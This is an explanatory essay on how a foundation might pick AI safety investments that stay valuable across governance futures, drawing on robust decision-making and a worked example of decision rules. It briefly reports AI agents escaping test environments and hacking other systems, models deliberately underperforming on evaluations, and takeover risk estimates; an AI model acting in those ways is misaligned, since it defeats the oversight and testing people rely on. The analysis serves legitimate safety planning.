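# Choosing AI safety investments that hold their value under light regulation, strict licensing or an international treaty

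## What a safety investment is and what makes one robust

A foundation that funds AI safety work usually commits its money for years at a time. Suppose one has to choose now, in December 2026, where three years of grants will go. Grantees will sign leases, hire staff and train for jobs that take a year to learn, so most of the money will be hard to recover. By the time it runs out, governments may have settled who decides what AI companies can build, but the foundation's board doesn't know how they will settle it.

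A safety investment is money, staff or time committed now to a practice meant to reduce serious harm from AI. The board's list has five such practices. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Incident reporting means collecting accounts of harms and near misses so that other developers and governments can learn from them and respond. Compute tracking means keeping count of the chips and processing power ("compute") that companies and states use to train and run AI models. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out why it produces its outputs. Security means guarding research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds the weights can run the model.

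How much good a safety investment does depends partly on the rules around it. A team that can count chips would be very useful to two governments that had signed a treaty limiting AI and wanted to check on each other, but might have little use without a treaty. The rules could still be anything from light regulation, where companies decide what to release, to strict licensing, where a national authority can refuse a release, to an international treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows how much proposals varied within a single summer. Bipartisan legislation in the US raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems, leading scientists called for a new international body, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside the leading labs.

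Setting priorities a year at a time helps a little. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, sets out the funder's priorities for 2026. But a new agenda redirects only new money, not grants that are already running.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer can use decades of claims to estimate quite well how many drivers will crash this year, even though it doesn't know which ones. This is ordinary risk, and the usual method suits it. That method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

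Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to results. Jan Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017), also includes disagreement over how much the outcomes matter, and gives three sources of deep uncertainty: complex systems have built-in limits to prediction, the people with a stake in them see different problems, and the systems keep changing, so nobody ever fully understands them. AI regulation seems to have all of these features. A board with a former regulator and a former AI engineer may not agree on how a licensing law would affect the accident rate, let alone on how likely such a law is.

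Existing forecasts are hard for the board to rely on because they change so much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research institute RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Between a 2022 survey of AI researchers and another in 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The 2023 respondents also put the full automation of labor at 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones sound much alike. Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions. These forecasts cover only the technology, so the board would also have to guess what governments will do about it.

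Probabilities are still useful for choosing among investments. Sarma and colleagues find that some inputs, such as trends in compute and capital investment, do have predictive value, and a board that was confident a treaty had a one-in-fifty chance would need an unusually good reason to spend half its budget preparing for one. *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an introductory article on LessWrong, therefore goes too far when it calls expected-utility reasoning (the multiply-and-add method the insurer uses) "virtually useless" under deep uncertainty. But the board cannot rank its options finely on a single set of odds and expect the ranking to be reliable.

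### From forecasts to stress tests

Planners usually "predict, then act". They first agree on how likely each future is, then pick the option that does best on those odds. Planners who cannot agree on the odds never get to the choice. If they agree but turn out to be wrong, the plan may fail badly in ways nobody has examined. The approach is also politically weak, because opponents can attack the forecast without engaging with the plan.

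The alternative is to start with a plan and test it against many futures, without first deciding which is most likely, to find the ones in which it fails. Planners then debate whether those futures are likely enough to worry about, which tends to be a much smaller debate.

In the early 1970s, the British operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead was working on how to judge the first decisions in a long plan. Long plans rarely survive intact, so an early decision deserves credit for the good outcomes it keeps possible, and it is robust if it keeps many of them possible. The 1989 book *Rational Analysis for a Problematic World* set this idea out as a systematic framework.

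RAND analysts reached a similar conclusion through combat simulation. In the early 1980s they were building detailed computer models of military campaigns, and colleagues doubted that the models were useful. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set sail, the doubters challenged the modelers to predict the war, since both sides' forces were public knowledge and the voyage left time for analysis. The modelers declined, saying their models were for insight. The doubters wondered what use insight was if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

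Steve Bankes, also at RAND, offered an answer in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of model. One kind combines all the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real world. The other, which he called exploratory, only traces what follows from a set of assumptions. Bankes argued that exploratory models are useful when validation is impossible, provided analysts run them many times over a well-chosen range of assumptions and study all the results together. On this view, instead of making a prediction, the modelers of 1982 could have helped the British decide which ships to bring.

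Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND built this into a method called robust decision-making, starting with a 1996 paper on climate policy. Analysts and decision-makers first write down their goals, their options, the uncertainties, and the relationships among them. They then model every option in hundreds or thousands of futures. They search the results, usually with a statistical algorithm, for the conditions that best separate success from failure, and use what they find to improve the options and test them again. The analysis identifies the assumptions on which a plan depends, but it does not produce a recommendation.

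An early study by David Robalino and Lempert shows what this can change. Economists broadly agreed that an ideal climate policy includes a price on carbon. They disagreed about whether governments should also subsidize clean technology, because subsidies had a mixed record and the case for them depended on factors that standard models represent poorly, such as how businesses learn from each other's experience with a new technology. Robalino and Lempert compared doing nothing, a carbon tax, a subsidy, and the tax and subsidy together. Their model simulated many separate producers choosing among energy technologies and had thirty uncertain inputs. They discarded combinations of inputs that failed to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy market shares, then used an algorithm to select the most varied set from the rest. This gave 1,611 futures consistent with the past,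 whose mid-21st-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

They calculated each policy's regret in each future, which is how much worse it did than the best of the four policies in that future. The combination of tax and subsidy held up well across the range of futures under two different rules for judging robustness. People who disagreed about the future of solar power could therefore still agree on a policy.

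Planners for the Colorado River had a problem closer to the foundation's, because they were choosing a portfolio. They had a long list of possible projects and no agreed forecast of supply or demand. So analysts worked out the best portfolio for each of many futures and counted how often each project appeared in it. The planners put the projects that appeared in most futures first and deferred the rest, which would go ahead or not depending on which future arrived. This mainly changed the timing, because the planners could start on the common projects without first agreeing on a forecast.

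The field is now called decision-making under deep uncertainty. It has had its own conferences since 2013 and a standard textbook since 2019, and its users include water agencies and transport planners. The Sacramento area's council of governments, for example, tested its 2016 transportation plan against 10,000 modeled futures. *Managing deep uncertainty* reduces the field to exploratory modeling (running many futures), adaptive planning (building plans that can change course) and joint sense-making (working through the results with the people who disagree).

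Rosenhead used "robust" to mean keeping options open. Others use it for a plan that gives up some best-case performance to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions, or for one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. In practice, a funder can call an investment robust if it performs acceptably in every governance future on the list, though it may not be the best in any of them. A governance future is a description of how advanced AI might come to be governed, used as a test case, not a prediction.

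A foundation that seeks robustness this way passes up the investment that would have done the most good under the regime that actually arrives. If it had solid grounds for expecting that regime, this was a mistake. The choice is also robust only across the futures that someone thought to write down. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) within one to four years. A three-year grant would span most of that period. They conclude that fixed investments, however sound, will not be enough if development speeds up, and they put particular weight on being able to change course.

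### How far the method has reached AI

Decision-making under deep uncertainty has not been applied very far in AI governance. The fullest attempt is a pair of forum articles from 2023, written for AI governance researchers. The series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, proposes simulating AI companies, governments and the public as separate agents, each with its own rules of behavior, and searching for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios. The uncertainties include the speed of capability gains, the number of secret AI projects and the public's willingness to push back. The series contains no results, and its author calls the two worked sketches, one on fairness and one on existential risk, rough and preliminary. When a reader asked what the conclusions would be, the author replied that it was hard to say before anyone had built the model. The author knew of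 no earlier use of the framework for AI governance. Previous modeling had relied mostly on game theory and standard economics.

The series' list of policy levers, the things a decision-maker can choose, includes lab security, monitoring of the chip supply chain, licenses for AI developers and advocacy for international treaties. That list makes sense for a government. A foundation can pay for security work or chip monitoring, but it cannot enact a licensing law and can at most help one pass. For a foundation, licenses and treaties therefore belong mostly with the uncertainties.

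The gap remained three years later. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposed an open-source model of this kind, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks, and was not aware of anyone doing such work. Drescher saw no major technical obstacle and worried more about whether think tanks would have the capacity to use the model. Other writers have recommended parts of the approach without carrying it out. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simulation is one of the most underused tools in AI governance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests robust decision-making for companies' safety policies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) offers an untested adaptive model for government, on the premise that sound governance cannot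 depend on one forecast.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a similar test that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, already uses. The group tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and it thinks many proposals fail this test. The test takes little effort and exposes vagueness, but each story covers only one future, so a proposal that passes could still fail in another.

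RAND has also published a strategy with much the same aim as robust decision-making. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the danger of an all-out race, in which each state expects the first to reach artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They model their strategy on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to build defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and they say the plan is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would take these measures whatever course the technology follows. They are meant to keep as many long-term options open as possible, which is close to what Rosenhead had in mind. However, the strategy is written for a national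 government worried about war, and it does not cover how a foundation should choose between interpretability and incident reporting.

No published study has run the full method on a portfolio of AI safety work. The problem seems well suited to it, because the uncertainty is deep, there are many options to combine, and the system is too complicated for anyone to trace the consequences in their head. Robalino and Lempert could discard every version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of data, but there is no comparable record of how a year of interpretability research, or a better incident database, changes the chance of a catastrophe. A simulation built today would mostly reproduce its builders' assumptions, and ten thousand runs might make those assumptions look better supported than they are. Building one could still be worthwhile, if only because the builders would have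 to write their assumptions down where others could criticize them.

For now, a funder has to examine the evidence on each practice separately to find out who has used it and under what rules, which problems it caught and missed, and whether anyone would still use the same staff, tools and data if the rules changed.

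## Setting out the governance futures to plan for

Before the foundation's board can judge any of the five practices, it has to write down the rules its grantees might work under. Labels such as "licensing" are too vague for this. One board member might picture an official who spends a week reading a company's test results, while another pictures an agency that can keep a model off the market for a year. An evaluation team would need quite different staff in the two cases.

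Five features of a regime are enough to show what a safety investment would be worth under it: who decides whether a company can build or release a model, what information the authorities can compel, what penalties they can impose, how much time safety researchers get before the next step up in capability, and whether rival states can check each other. Some practices depend mainly on one feature, as chip counting does on whether rival states can check each other. Interpretability research is slow, so it depends heavily on the time available. Evaluators need access to the model and someone who will act on their findings.

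| Feature | Light regulation | Strict licensing | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on building and release | The company | A national authority, which can refuse | Each government, within limits it has agreed with the others |
| What information the authorities can compel | Little beyond what disclosure rules cover | Test results, safety plans and access to the model | The same, plus the location and use of large stocks of chips |
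| Penalties | Bad publicity, and lawsuits after a harm | Refusal, fines and removal from the market | National penalties, plus whatever other states do about a breach |
| Time before the next capability step | Whatever lead a company chooses to give up | The length of a review, probably weeks or months | Years |
| Whether rival states can check each other | No | No | Yes |

The table's columns are pure types. No government has fully adopted the second or third, and every arrangement that exists or that politicians have proposed as of late 2026 differs from the table in at least one respect.

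### Light regulation and the White House accord

The United States is close to the light-regulation future. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised several layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

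The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

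A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the accord provides no fine. The company still decides what to release, and its auditor can't delay a release. The auditor will presumably see only what the company has agreed to show. The accord also gives safety researchers no extra time before the next model. It does create work for the people a foundation might train, because six large companies need an auditor by December 31.

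Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had objected to this kind of arrangement before the signing. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and many other organizations wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

The signatories disagree on whether the accord is an endpoint. The accord itself refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and seemed to regard the matter as settled. A board should probably plan for light regulation that could last for years or be replaced within a year.

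### Licensing in Washington and Brussels

An American licensing law might resemble the bill that senators were negotiating in September. John Thune, the majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms Reuters reported. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

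A government power to block is weaker than strict licensing. A company that needs a license has to wait for approval, so it has a reason to produce evidence that its model is safe. If the government can only block, the company can go ahead unless officials step in, and the officials must quickly find their own evidence of danger that will hold up in court. Evaluators would be busy under either rule, but they would work for different clients and to a different standard of proof.

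None of this became law. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. That day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cites in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Earlier in the month the Republican John Kennedy had failed to pass an AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Both men had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks, so these failures are weak evidence about how an ordinary vote would go.

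*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes three other pending bills, all with sponsors from both parties. One, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. A House bill would require a kill switch that a human can activate, and the Frontier Act is a broader House proposal. On the other side, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

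After the November 3 midterm elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but they do not expect it to end the American patchwork of AI rules. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they ran the September talks. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House.

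Licensing looks more likely than it did in October, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. His term ends in January 2029, and a three-year grant made this month would run until the end of that year, so the board has to consider the next president as well as this one.

Amodei has since proposed rules closer to licensing than the Senate draft. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that such rules would serve the companies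 they regulate.

Blocking training is a bigger power than blocking release, because a company can do a great deal with a model it never releases, including using it for its own research. A regulator who acts only at release may step in after the dangerous period has begun.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Companies do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers are closer to recall than to licensing. Still, the Commission can inspect models and penalize providers in ways that no US federal authority can.

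The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the EU has real authority over products but much less over lab work before release.

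### What a treaty might look like

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives the most detailed description of a treaty. In it, the United States and China make a deal to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving AI in a runaway process, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give the four principles behind the deal in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario. Governments keep AI research to an ordinary pace to gain time. AI projects publish nearly everything about how they train models, but keep customers' conversations private. The technology spreads widely, so that no company or president alone owns an army of AI researchers. Finally, the parties keep the slowdown reversible by agreeing that, if the deal collapses,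 they will destroy the data centers built since it began. Otherwise, a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the old one and go correspondingly faster.

In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and other countries verify what it is doing, without a world regulator. Plan A treats this as feasible because about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centers that states could declare. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are better than top human experts, and the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to make stronger systems safe. This gives safety work around a decade, whereas the accord gives it no time.

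Kokotajlo doubts that any of this would begin with a grand signing ceremony. He expects something more like the wartime coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, when hundreds of officials on each side were in constant contact while the two governments still distrusted and spied on each other. If he is right, people who can talk to their Chinese counterparts about AI safety could be as scarce as people who can inspect a data center.

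Plan A, or something like it, has a 5 to 20% chance of happening, by its authors' estimate. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list. Its detail is useful to a funder because it shows which skills and tools a treaty would need. But the detail shouldn't make a treaty seem more likely, since each added detail must also come true for the scenario to happen as written. Kokotajlo also cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Current leaders are far from supporting such a plan. In the same September post in which he dismissed the danger, Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

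Treaties could limit very different things. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that restricting data centers would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. That reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of discoveries, much as they do for nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he was open to a stricter version if there were political will for it. Another commenter, who had helped build the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving, but at a slower pace.

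This completely changes the value of some work to a funder, and a board that plans for a single "treaty" scenario will miss it. Guarding the details of how a company trains its models would have little value under Plan A, because the company would have to publish them. Under the stricter treaty, those details would be among the world's most closely held secrets.

Britain's proposal is much more modest. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists its proposed topics as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure across borders would be a real change in the second feature. But none of these topics would cap how capable models may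 become, so unless negotiators add a cap, safety researchers would have about as much time as they have now. The Compact might still lead to a stronger agreement.

### Two stress cases

Some possible futures fit none of the three columns, and two of them are dangerous enough to test a portfolio against. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four trajectories and list about 400 research questions that bear on them. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop frontier AI development and probably use them. "Light-Touch" resembles the present. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects. The authors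 rate each for four kinds of catastrophe:

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, based on their view that superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. Someone more hopeful about alignment would score the middle rows differently. The low scores in the first row are for a halt that holds, which Barnett and Scher concede would be difficult to put in place.

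Under a national project, one government would control building and release, see everything and share little. It would guard model weights and research secrets closely, since the plan includes keeping them from crossing borders. It would also have to know how far ahead it was, which MIRI's *Summary* notes is hard to measure, partly because models may deliberately underperform on evaluations. The project would therefore want good evaluators and security engineers, but it might not want them from outside. A grantee that relies on publishing its findings for influence might lose both access and audience, while one that had trained people the government could hire, or written methods it could copy, would keep some of its value.

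*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. The existence of such a list is mildly encouraging, because it means that safety work prepared under today's rules could have a place in such a project.

In the sabotage case, no authority approves AI projects, so each state decides how far to push its program by guessing what its rivals would tolerate. A state that goes too far risks cyberattacks, tampering with its models and, at the extreme, the destruction of its data centers or chip factories. Slower progress might give safety researchers more time, but nobody could tell them how long the slowdown would last.

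Better security could make the standoff more dangerous, though it seems helpful in nearly every other future. Barnett and Scher point out that the standoff requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but exposed enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere with it. A company that made itself impossible to spy on could frighten its country's rivals into acting early.

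### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Each of the five plans, A to E, needs less political will than the one before and leaves safety researchers less time.

Greenblatt's Plan A belongs under the treaty, since it requires strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years of safety work during a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. Kokotajlo's team also uses the name Plan A for its own, broadly similar scenario. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work. This is closest to the national project, though MIRI's version of that project uses the lead to win a race.

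The other three fit under light regulation. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then hands over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, the company as a whole barely cares, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, so the main task is to build the will to make one.

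No plan on this list is specific to strict licensing, but Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is at the very bottom of the range for Plan C. A law requiring such a wait would make every American lab do briefly what Greenblatt hopes the leading lab might do by choice. It would also keep a careful company from losing ground to a careless American competitor, though not to a Chinese one.

According to an abstract of his post, Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This gap is the best reason to care which regime arrives. The 7% is about half of Kokotajlo's figure for his own Plan A, but Kokotajlo estimated the chance of total catastrophe, which may include more than takeover. Both figures are personal estimates that no data can currently check.

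Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This could be right even though Plan A is far safer, partly because Plan A needs a degree of cooperation that may never come. Plan A also leaves less risk to remove. If its risk is 7%, perfect safety work could remove at most seven percentage points, although the 7% presumably already assumes ten years of good work. Barnett and Scher also think the present course is very dangerous, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion and put most of their effort into preparing for a halt. They disagree with Greenblatt partly about how much people inside a company can achieve in a few months. Plan C will seem close to worthless to a funder who thinks alignment takes years, but very good value to one who thinks a determined team could do most of the work in six months.

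Greenblatt's scheme also shows a weakness in the table of features. The rules are the same in C, D and E, but the time for safety work ranges from nine months to almost none. The board doesn't need three extra columns for this, but it should ask whether each investment would depend, under light regulation, on a company that wants to be careful.

### Choosing futures that can change a decision

A future is worth including if it would make some investments look better and others worse. A planner can check this by writing down what each future would require from an evaluator, an incident database, a chip counter, an interpretability researcher and a security engineer. If the five answers are the same for two futures, the planner can merge them.

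Many lists of futures would become much shorter under this check. Suppose the board considers one future in which the six companies keep to the accord, one in which ten more companies sign it, and one in which Congress turns it into a disclosure law. In all three, the company decides what to release, safety researchers get no additional time, and China and the United States cannot check each other. All three are versions of the present, even if they feel different to people who follow Washington closely, so a portfolio that did well in all of them would have been tested against only one kind of future.

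The opposite mistake is to work out one attractive future in great detail and then fund whatever it needs. Plan A is 5 to 20% likely by its authors' estimate, so a portfolio built entirely around it would be preparing for something that probably won't happen. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends sketching several branches before following any one far, because the first branches carry the most probability. The essay names Barnett and Scher's four trajectories as the broadest plan so far.

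Boards can also go wrong by planning only for pure types of governance, because the world in December 2026 is already a mixture. An American company can train a model under a voluntary accord and then sell it in Europe, where the Commission can evaluate it, restrict it and fine the company. This differs from moderate regulation everywhere, since European officials have compulsory access and penalties, American ones have neither, and nobody has given safety researchers more time. An evaluator might send similar results to an auditor in California, who can only advise, and to an official in Brussels, who can act on them. An investment in evaluations could therefore be very useful without any new American law, provided the results are good enough for a regulator to use and the company wants to sell the model in Europe. It would be less useful for a model that stays in the lab.

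One future can also lead to another. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would make licensing a stage on the way to a treaty. Inspectors trained under American licensing would then already know much of what a treaty required. A board that treats licensing and a treaty as alternatives will undervalue these inspectors, because it will count them under licensing but not under the treaty.

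For grants that last three years, a future should come off the list only if something has made it close to impossible, and a blocked bill does not meet that standard. The Senate's failures in September seemed to rule out licensing, but five weeks later voters gave Congress to the other party.

A reasonable list for this foundation would have the three main futures, the mixture of European enforcement and American voluntarism, and the two stress cases. The stress cases can be less precise, because they mainly serve to reveal investments that would become useless or do harm. Assessing five practices under six futures takes thirty judgments. Most will be rough, and a board can argue through them in a day or two. Ten futures would require fifty judgments, and the board would probably start copying its answers from one future to the next.

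## Comparing investments across futures: the rules and a worked example

Even if the board agreed on a score for every practice in every future, it would still need a rule for turning the scores into a choice. There are several such rules, and two boards with identical scores can fund different practices if they use different rules.

This small example compares four possible investments across the three main futures. "Company-run testing" means evaluations that AI companies carry out or commission themselves. "License review staff" are people trained to judge license applications, and "treaty inspection hardware" is equipment that lets one state check how another is using its chips. Each number in the table is a payoff, which is how much the investment would reduce risk in that future if it received the whole budget.

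| Investment | Light regulation | Strict licensing | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Company-run testing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| License review staff | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Treaty inspection hardware | 0 | 2 | 10 |

These payoffs are invented to show how the rules work, not to estimate what the investments are worth. A 5 also has to mean the same amount of risk reduction in every column. That would be hard to ensure with real investments, because the futures may start from very different levels of danger (Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, for instance, run from 7% to 75%).

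### Expected value

In the formulas below, u(i, j) is the payoff of investment i in future j, and p(j) is the probability of that future. Expected value is the car insurer's method, and the board chooses the investment with the highest total:

EV(i) = Σⱼ p(j) × u(i, j)

Suppose the board gives light regulation a probability of 0.6, licensing 0.3 and a treaty 0.1. The totals are:

- Security: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.0 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 5.4
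- Company-run testing: 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 6.0
- License review staff: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.8
- Treaty inspection hardware: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6

The board would fund company-run testing, mostly because testing does best in the future that the board thinks likeliest.

### Three rules that use no probabilities

Maximin, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, looks only at the worst that each investment could do. The board finds the lowest payoff in each row and chooses the investment whose lowest payoff is highest:

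choose the i with the largest minⱼ u(i, j)

The lowest payoffs are 5 for security, 3 for testing, 1 for license review staff and 0 for inspection hardware, so the board would fund security.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, works from each investment's regret, its gap from the best payoff in the same future:

r(i, j) = maxₖ u(k, j) − u(i, j)

The best payoffs are 7 under light regulation (testing), 9 under licensing (license review staff) and 10 under a treaty (inspection hardware). Each investment's regret in a given future is the best payoff in that column minus the investment's own payoff.

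| Investment | Light regulation | Strict licensing | International treaty | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7 − 5 = 2 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Company-run testing | 7 − 7 = 0 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 |
| License review staff | 7 − 1 = 6 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 |
| Treaty inspection hardware | 7 − 0 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 7 |

The board then chooses the investment with the smallest worst regret. This is again security, with a worst regret of 4, even though it isn't the best investment in any of the three futures.

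Satisficing means settling for good enough. The board sets a threshold t, counts the futures in which each investment reaches it, and chooses the investment with the highest count:

N(i) = the number of futures j in which u(i, j) ≥ t

With a threshold of 5, security passes in all three futures, testing and license review staff in two each, and inspection hardware in one. The ranking changes with the threshold. At 3, testing ties with security. At 7, security passes in no future, while each of the others passes in one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends a version of this rule, called robust satisficing, for cases in which trying to maximize expected value may be self-deceptive. The decision-maker first asks what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that would produce it in the widest set of circumstances.

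### How far the odds have to move

A board that uses expected value can check how much its choice depends on the odds. Suppose its members agree that light regulation is twice as likely as licensing but disagree about the chance of a treaty, p. Light regulation then has a probability of 2(1 − p)/3 and licensing (1 − p)/3. The expected values of security and inspection hardware are:

- Security: 5 × 2(1 − p)/3 + 6 × (1 − p)/3 + 6p = 16/3 + 2p/3
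- Inspection hardware: 0 × 2(1 − p)/3 + 2 × (1 − p)/3 + 10p = 2/3 + 28p/3

The hardware is the better investment when 2/3 + 28p/3 is more than 16/3 + 2p/3. This simplifies to 26p > 14, or p > 7/13, which is about 54%. A board would need to think a treaty more likely than not before it put the whole budget into inspection hardware instead of security.

The same method gives 19/3 − 10p/3 for testing, which falls below security once the chance of a treaty passes 25%. So testing is best below 25%, security from 25% to about 54%, and inspection hardware above that. The AI Futures Project's estimate for its own Plan A, 5 to 20%, is entirely within the range where testing is best. Two board members at opposite ends of that estimate would both fund testing, so they wouldn't need to agree on how likely a treaty is.

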